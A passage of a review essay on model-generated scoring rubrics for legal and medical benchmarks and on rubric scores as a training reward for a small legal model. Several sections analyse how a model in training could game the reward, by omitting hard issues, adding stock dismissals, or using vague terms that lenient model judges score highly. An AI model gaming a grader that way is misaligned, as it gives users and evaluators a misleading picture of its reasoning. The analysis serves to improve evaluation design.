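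A keyword filter probably also removes cases with only one possible order. Suppose a borrower refuses to repay a loan and argues, without success, that the lender owes him compensation for damages. The filter would remove this case because the judgment mentions compensation for damages, even though the court only orders him to repay the loan.

The filter removes discretion over amounts, but much of the judgment involved in applying the law remains. LEGIT includes 478 challenges to a refusal of refugee status and 281 to the loss of a driving licence. Such cases can depend on whether a witness is credible or a penalty is too harsh, and two careful judges could disagree about either question.

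A model trained on this dataset gets little or no practice with traffic accidents, medical negligence or sentencing. Yet most of these cases would suit an issue tree. A tree for a traffic accident could include the issues of whether the driver was negligent and whether the negligence caused the injury. The only obstacle is scoring the final order. Lee and colleagues could have kept the damages cases by scoring only their issues, or by having an expert set a range of acceptable amounts.

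### Fifty cases checked out of 24,106

To estimate the quality of the training cases, the researchers inspected 50 of them at random, with 306 issues.

| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Facts: unclear who or what a pronoun or blacked-out name refers to | 14% of cases |
| Facts: wording that is not neutral | 10% of cases |
| Facts: important numbers blacked out in the judgment | 6% of cases |
| Facts: much of the information is in a missing attachment | 2% of cases |
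| Issues: an argument with no basis in the facts | 5.2% of issues |
| Issues: no meaningful content | 0.7% of issues |
| Issues: a duplicate of another issue | 0.3% of issues |

They judged 46 of the 50 cases (92%) answerable, three partly answerable because the missing numbers affected more than a quarter of the issues, and one unanswerable. If the same share holds for all 24,106 training cases, about 1,900 are not fully answerable. With a sample of 50, the true number could be from about 800 to 4,500.

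The 5.2% figure understates the problem of arguments without a basis in the facts, since there is one in every three cases. For example, a defendant might have claimed without evidence that the plaintiff sued too late. Someone who reads only the facts has no reason to mention this claim, but loses points for leaving it out. The court always rejects such arguments, so a model in training could learn to add a stock sentence dismissing the usual defences.

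The list has no category for an issue that the court decided but the tree omits, or for a conclusion that the model recorded wrongly. Either the researchers found no such errors or they did not look for them. Lee and colleagues also cite the lawyers' close agreement as proof that the test rubrics are good. But the lawyers used the trees to score answers, and were not instructed to check whether a tree matched its judgment.

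### Rubrics from bar exam solutions

An exam solution is in some ways a better source than a judgment, because its author wrote it to show a complete answer. In *Korean Canonical Legal Benchmark*, Oh, Hwang and On (2025) used published expert solutions to 169 essay questions from the Korean bar exam. With an attorney's help, they drafted a sample rubric for one question each in civil, criminal and public law. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the sample, a question and its expert solution, and prompted it to write criteria on the issues, the rules, their application and the conclusion. This produced 2,739 criteria, about 16 per question.

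In one question, a man injured in an assault sues his friend for damages. One criterion requires the answer to explain that suing for only part of a sum does not stop the limitation period for the rest. A LEGIT-style issue tree might record only that part of the claim came too late. LEGIT's filter would probably have removed the case because it concerns damages.

Three attorneys reviewed 744 of the criteria, or 27%, and corrected 13 of them. Because this error rate was under 2%, Oh and colleagues used the other 1,995 without review. At the same rate, about 35 of those would be faulty, which seems acceptable for a benchmark.

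The attorneys were also told to add criteria for important issues the model had overlooked, but the published result gives only the number of corrections, which is little guide to what the model missed. Someone who reads a plausible list of criteria may also be less likely to think of another one. Partly to avoid this, *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had people write all 2,593 criteria of its benchmark from scratch.

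Oh and colleagues also had their model judge score the expert solutions with the generated rubrics, and the solutions earned 99.2% of the points. This helps check for invented criteria, since a criterion with no basis in the solution would have lowered the score. It can't reveal omissions, because the solutions would also have scored close to 100% if each rubric had contained only one criterion from its solution.

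An expert solution also doesn't show how to weight the criteria. The researchers divided each question's exam total equally among its criteria. In Weber's case, each of the five criteria would then be worth 2 points, including the one about the invoice, which the expert had given 4. The answer that skips the invoice would rise from 3 points to 4, and the one with the invented rule from 1 to 2. Nagl lists other things a solution leaves open, such as which alternatives are equally good and what an examiner can expect from a candidate under exam conditions. He suggests that a model drafting a rubric should mark whether each criterion comes from the task, the solution, the examiner's notes or the model's own assumption. The examiner could then concentrate on the assumptions.

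Six attorneys later applied the generated rubrics to 41 answers. Scores from the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, correlated with theirs at about 0.8 overall, at 0.88 on questions worth up to 20 points and at about 0.7 on questions worth more. These figures show how well the judge applied the rubrics, but not whether the rubrics were good, because the attorneys used the same ones.

### Generated criteria next to expert ones

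To find out what a generated rubric omits, researchers need an expert rubric for the same question. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) compares generated rubrics with criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Qwen3-14B, a small model from 2025, wrote its own criteria for 300 questions without being given a reference solution.

In one question, a woman in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit asked what to do if there were complications. The physicians' criteria included what to do if the umbilical cord comes out first (raising the hips and not pushing the cord back in). The model's criteria were sensible but general, such as listing warning signs and recommending a transfer to a hospital.

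Across all questions, the model missed 56% of the physicians' criteria, and 56% of its own criteria matched none of the physicians'. Two criteria count as a match if their similarity is at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the similarity measure relies on shared words, the model may have expressed some of the missed criteria in different words.

Dhole then scored the same physician-written answers with both sets of rubrics, and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.43. The answers averaged 37% with the expert rubrics and −4% with the generated ones. Dhole attributes the weakness of the generated rubrics to criteria that are too general, but the published example has a simpler fault. One criterion reads "Avoids making definitive diagnoses without clinical assessment" and is worth −2 points, so a good answer loses points for meeting it. Five of the ten criteria have this error. An answer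 that meets all ten earns 17 points and loses 17, so it scores 0. A human reviewer would notice this immediately, and a stronger model would probably not make the mistake.

The model did better when it also received the physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. It missed 41% of the criteria, and the rank correlation rose to 0.55, but more of its criteria repeated one another. A legal team could try the same by having experts write rubrics for a few hundred questions and giving the model the rubrics for the most similar questions as examples.

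Sharma and colleagues had a model add qualifications and examples to criteria that people had written. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged answers with the longer criteria, its agreement with human verdicts (macro F1) fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Short examples inside the criteria, by contrast, had raised agreement by one to three points. The human verdicts were probably based on the original criteria, in which case the drop mainly shows that the additions changed what the criteria meant. The people who wrote the criteria had backgrounds in science or technology and were not necessarily specialists in the subject of each question.

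| Study | What the model received | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | a court judgment | faults in 306 extracted issues | 6% faulty |
| Oh and colleagues | a question and an expert solution | attorneys' corrections to 744 criteria | 2% corrected |
| Dhole | a question | physicians' criteria that the model missed | 56% missed |
| Dhole | a question and rubrics for similar questions | the same | 41% missed |
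| Sharma and colleagues | expert criteria to expand | change in agreement between judge and humans | down about 0.20 |

The 56% and 2% error rates in the table measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show how much a reference solution helps, though it surely does help. The 2% comes from attorneys who looked for faults in the criteria they were given, while the 56% comes from Dhole, who looked for expert criteria that were missing. Two physicians writing independently would also miss some of each other's criteria, and without knowing how many, it is hard to say how bad 56% is. For law, comparing the separate expert drafts behind each *LexRubric* rubric could provide that baseline.

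Nagl recommends that a study of generated legal rubrics check three things separately: whether the rubric measures the skill the task tests, whether the judge applies it correctly, and whether the examiner's review improves the final grades. He would compare the generated rubrics, before and after expert revision, with an expert's own rubric and with a judge that has no rubric. If a generated rubric differs from the expert's, someone should first decide whether it is wrong, because it may contain a defensible line of reasoning that the expert overlooked.

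### Rubric scores as a training reward

Researchers can also use rubrics to train models. In mathematics, a program can often check a model's final answer, and training can reward correct answers. There is no such simple check for a legal memo. *Rubrics as Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Gunjal and colleagues, proposed using rubric scores as the reward in fields that lack one. According to Dhole, it reported better results with rubric scores than with a single overall score, and several other studies have since adopted the method.

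Lee and colleagues applied the idea to law in the training run described in the section on costs. Their method, GRPO, compares the score r of each of the model's eight answers to a case with the others in the group:

advantage = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training reinforces answers with a positive advantage. Only differences in score within the group matter, so the model learns nothing from a case if all eight answers score the same.

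A good reason to score the reasoning as well as the result is that it can separate answers that all get the result wrong. If a model has a 10% chance of predicting the order in a hard case, all eight of its answers will be wrong 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and a reward for the order alone gives each of them zero. With points for issues, an answer that identifies four issues scores higher than one that identifies two.

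The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model from 2025, with the LEGIT score as its reward. Gemma-3-27B was the judge during training, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the trained model on the 300 test cases. Using a second judge was sensible because a model can adapt to what one judge scores highly, as the experiments with optimised prompts showed. They also deducted 5 points for text that repeated itself or switched languages.

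### Better predictions, fewer issues

The first two rows of the table show the model before and after training. In the other three, the untrained model received legal sources along with the case.

| Gemma-3-4B | Final order (5) | Issues raised (2) | Issues decided correctly (3) | Total (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 1.82 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 4.02 |
| trained on rubric scores | 2.61 | 1.07 | 1.13 | 4.81 |
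| with law found by word search | 1.99 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 4.42 |
| with law found by similarity of meaning | 2.07 | 1.20 | 1.12 | 4.40 |
| with the sources the court cited | 1.94 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 4.63 |

After training, the small model scored about as well as the untrained Gemma-3-27B, which reached 4.82. The small model predicted 52% of the orders correctly, up from 36% before training. It raised 54% of the issues, down from 60%, but decided about 70% of those correctly, up from 56%.

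Lee and colleagues conclude that rewarding good reasoning leads to better results, but the model's points for reasoning hardly changed. It earned 2.19 points for issues before training (1.19 + 1.00) and 2.20 afterwards (1.07 + 1.13). The whole gain came from predicting the court's order. Some of that gain could come from learning how Korean courts usually decide certain types of case, which would improve the predictions without improving the analysis. Comparing the model with a fixed guess for each type of case would show how much.

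Lee and colleagues' better evidence comes from a second training run that rewarded only the order. That model reached a total of 4.31 and predicted fewer orders correctly than the one trained on the full score, even though the order was all it was trained to predict. Scoring the issues therefore seems to have helped the model learn, perhaps because it could still learn from groups in which every order was wrong. But scoring them also increased the training time from 18.6 to 41.6 hours. Lee and colleagues ran each version only once, so part of the difference in results may be luck.

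### Why the score rewards leaving issues out

The scoring rule appears to encourage a model to raise as many issues as it can. In a case with seven issues, an answer earns 2/7 = 0.29 points for each issue it raises but decides wrongly, and 5/7 = 0.71 for each it raises and decides correctly. Raising an issue never directly lowers the score.

Raising an issue can lower the model's score, because a wrong decision on it may lead to the wrong final order, which loses 5 points. If raising a difficult issue makes the correct order 15 percentage points less likely, the expected loss is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points, more than the model can earn on the issue.

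Weber's case shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the court has ordered the refund, and the tree's two issues are whether she is a consumer and whether she cancelled in time. A model can deal with the first issue in three ways.

| The answer … | Order | Issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| skips the consumer question and finds the cancellation in time | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| finds that Weber is a consumer and cancelled in time | 5 | 5 | 10 |
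| finds that she is not a consumer and stops | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If the model decides the consumer question correctly with probability p, raising it scores 10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p points on average. This exceeds the 7.5 points for skipping it only if p is above 72%, so a less reliable model does better by skipping the only hard question in the case. The example assumes that skipping the question leads to the right order. When the court refuses the refund, skipping leads to the wrong order, so it improves the average score only if the obvious result is usually right.

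Lee and colleagues explain the drop in issues in a similar way. In their earlier tests, Gemma-3-12B decided 49% of the larger issues correctly when it raised none of their sub-issues, but only 29% when it got at least one sub-issue wrong. A model in training could therefore learn to avoid sub-issues it finds difficult. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the drop might also occur just because the trained model writes shorter answers.

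A lawyer would not welcome this change. A client can often cope with a memo that misjudges the invoice, because someone else may correct the mistake. But if the memo omits the invoice, the problem may go unnoticed until the seller's lawyer raises it.

The tree shows which issues the order depends on, so a possible remedy is for the program to award the 5 points for the order only if the answer raises the main issues directly below it. Skipping the consumer question would then earn 2.5 points instead of 7.5, and raising it would score higher on average once p exceeds 17%. But the trees would have to be free of arguments with no basis in the facts, because such an argument could block the points for a good answer.

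### Whether lawyers would see the improvement

The judge used in training, Gemma-3-27B, is a further reason for caution. On the 44 answers that lawyers also scored, it agreed with the lawyers at an alpha of only 0.40, less than the smaller Gemma-3-12B did. It agreed more with Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 0.66, so the two judges may share mistakes, and testing with the second gives limited protection. If Gemma-3-27B is as lenient about similar legal concepts as Gemini 2.0 Flash, training could have taught the model to use vague terms that both judges score highly.

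The published results for the trained model include no scores from lawyers. At the earlier estimate of about $27 per answer, lawyers could score the model's answers to 50 test cases, before and after training, for around $2,700. They should also say which version they would rather rely on.

### Supplying the law instead of training

Giving the model legal sources had a different effect from training. The researchers collected all the statutes and Supreme Court decisions cited in LEGIT, searched them by two methods using each case's facts and claim, and put the ten best results in front of the case. Both methods raised all three parts of the untrained model's score at least slightly.

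The gain is surprising, because the word search found only about 4% of the sources the court had cited. Lee and colleagues suspect that reading any legal text prompts the model to reason more like a lawyer. They could test this by giving the model ten random statutes. If the score rises just as much, the gain doesn't depend on which sources the search finds.

When given the sources the court had cited, Gemma-3-4B raised 73% of the issues instead of 60%. It decided about 57% of those correctly, almost the same share as before. The sources therefore helped this model more with finding issues than with deciding them, while training helped it more with deciding them. GPT-4.1 gained more from the same sources and improved at both, and its total score rose from 5.71 to 6.98.

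The effect is similar on the Korean bar exam questions. When Oh and colleagues supplied the precedents cited in the expert solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60.5% to 74.9% and Gemma 3 27B's from 23.6% to 44.0%. But in both studies, the supplied sources come from the same text as the rubric. A list of the precedents in the solution shows the model which issues the solution covers, and some criteria require the content of those precedents. In practice, a lawyer or a search system has to find the sources first, so the results with ordinary search better indicate what to expect.

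Lee and colleagues expect training and search to work well together, since training improves the decisions and search improves the coverage, but they did not test the combination. A model trained to avoid doubtful issues might ignore the ones that search finds, unless the reward changes.
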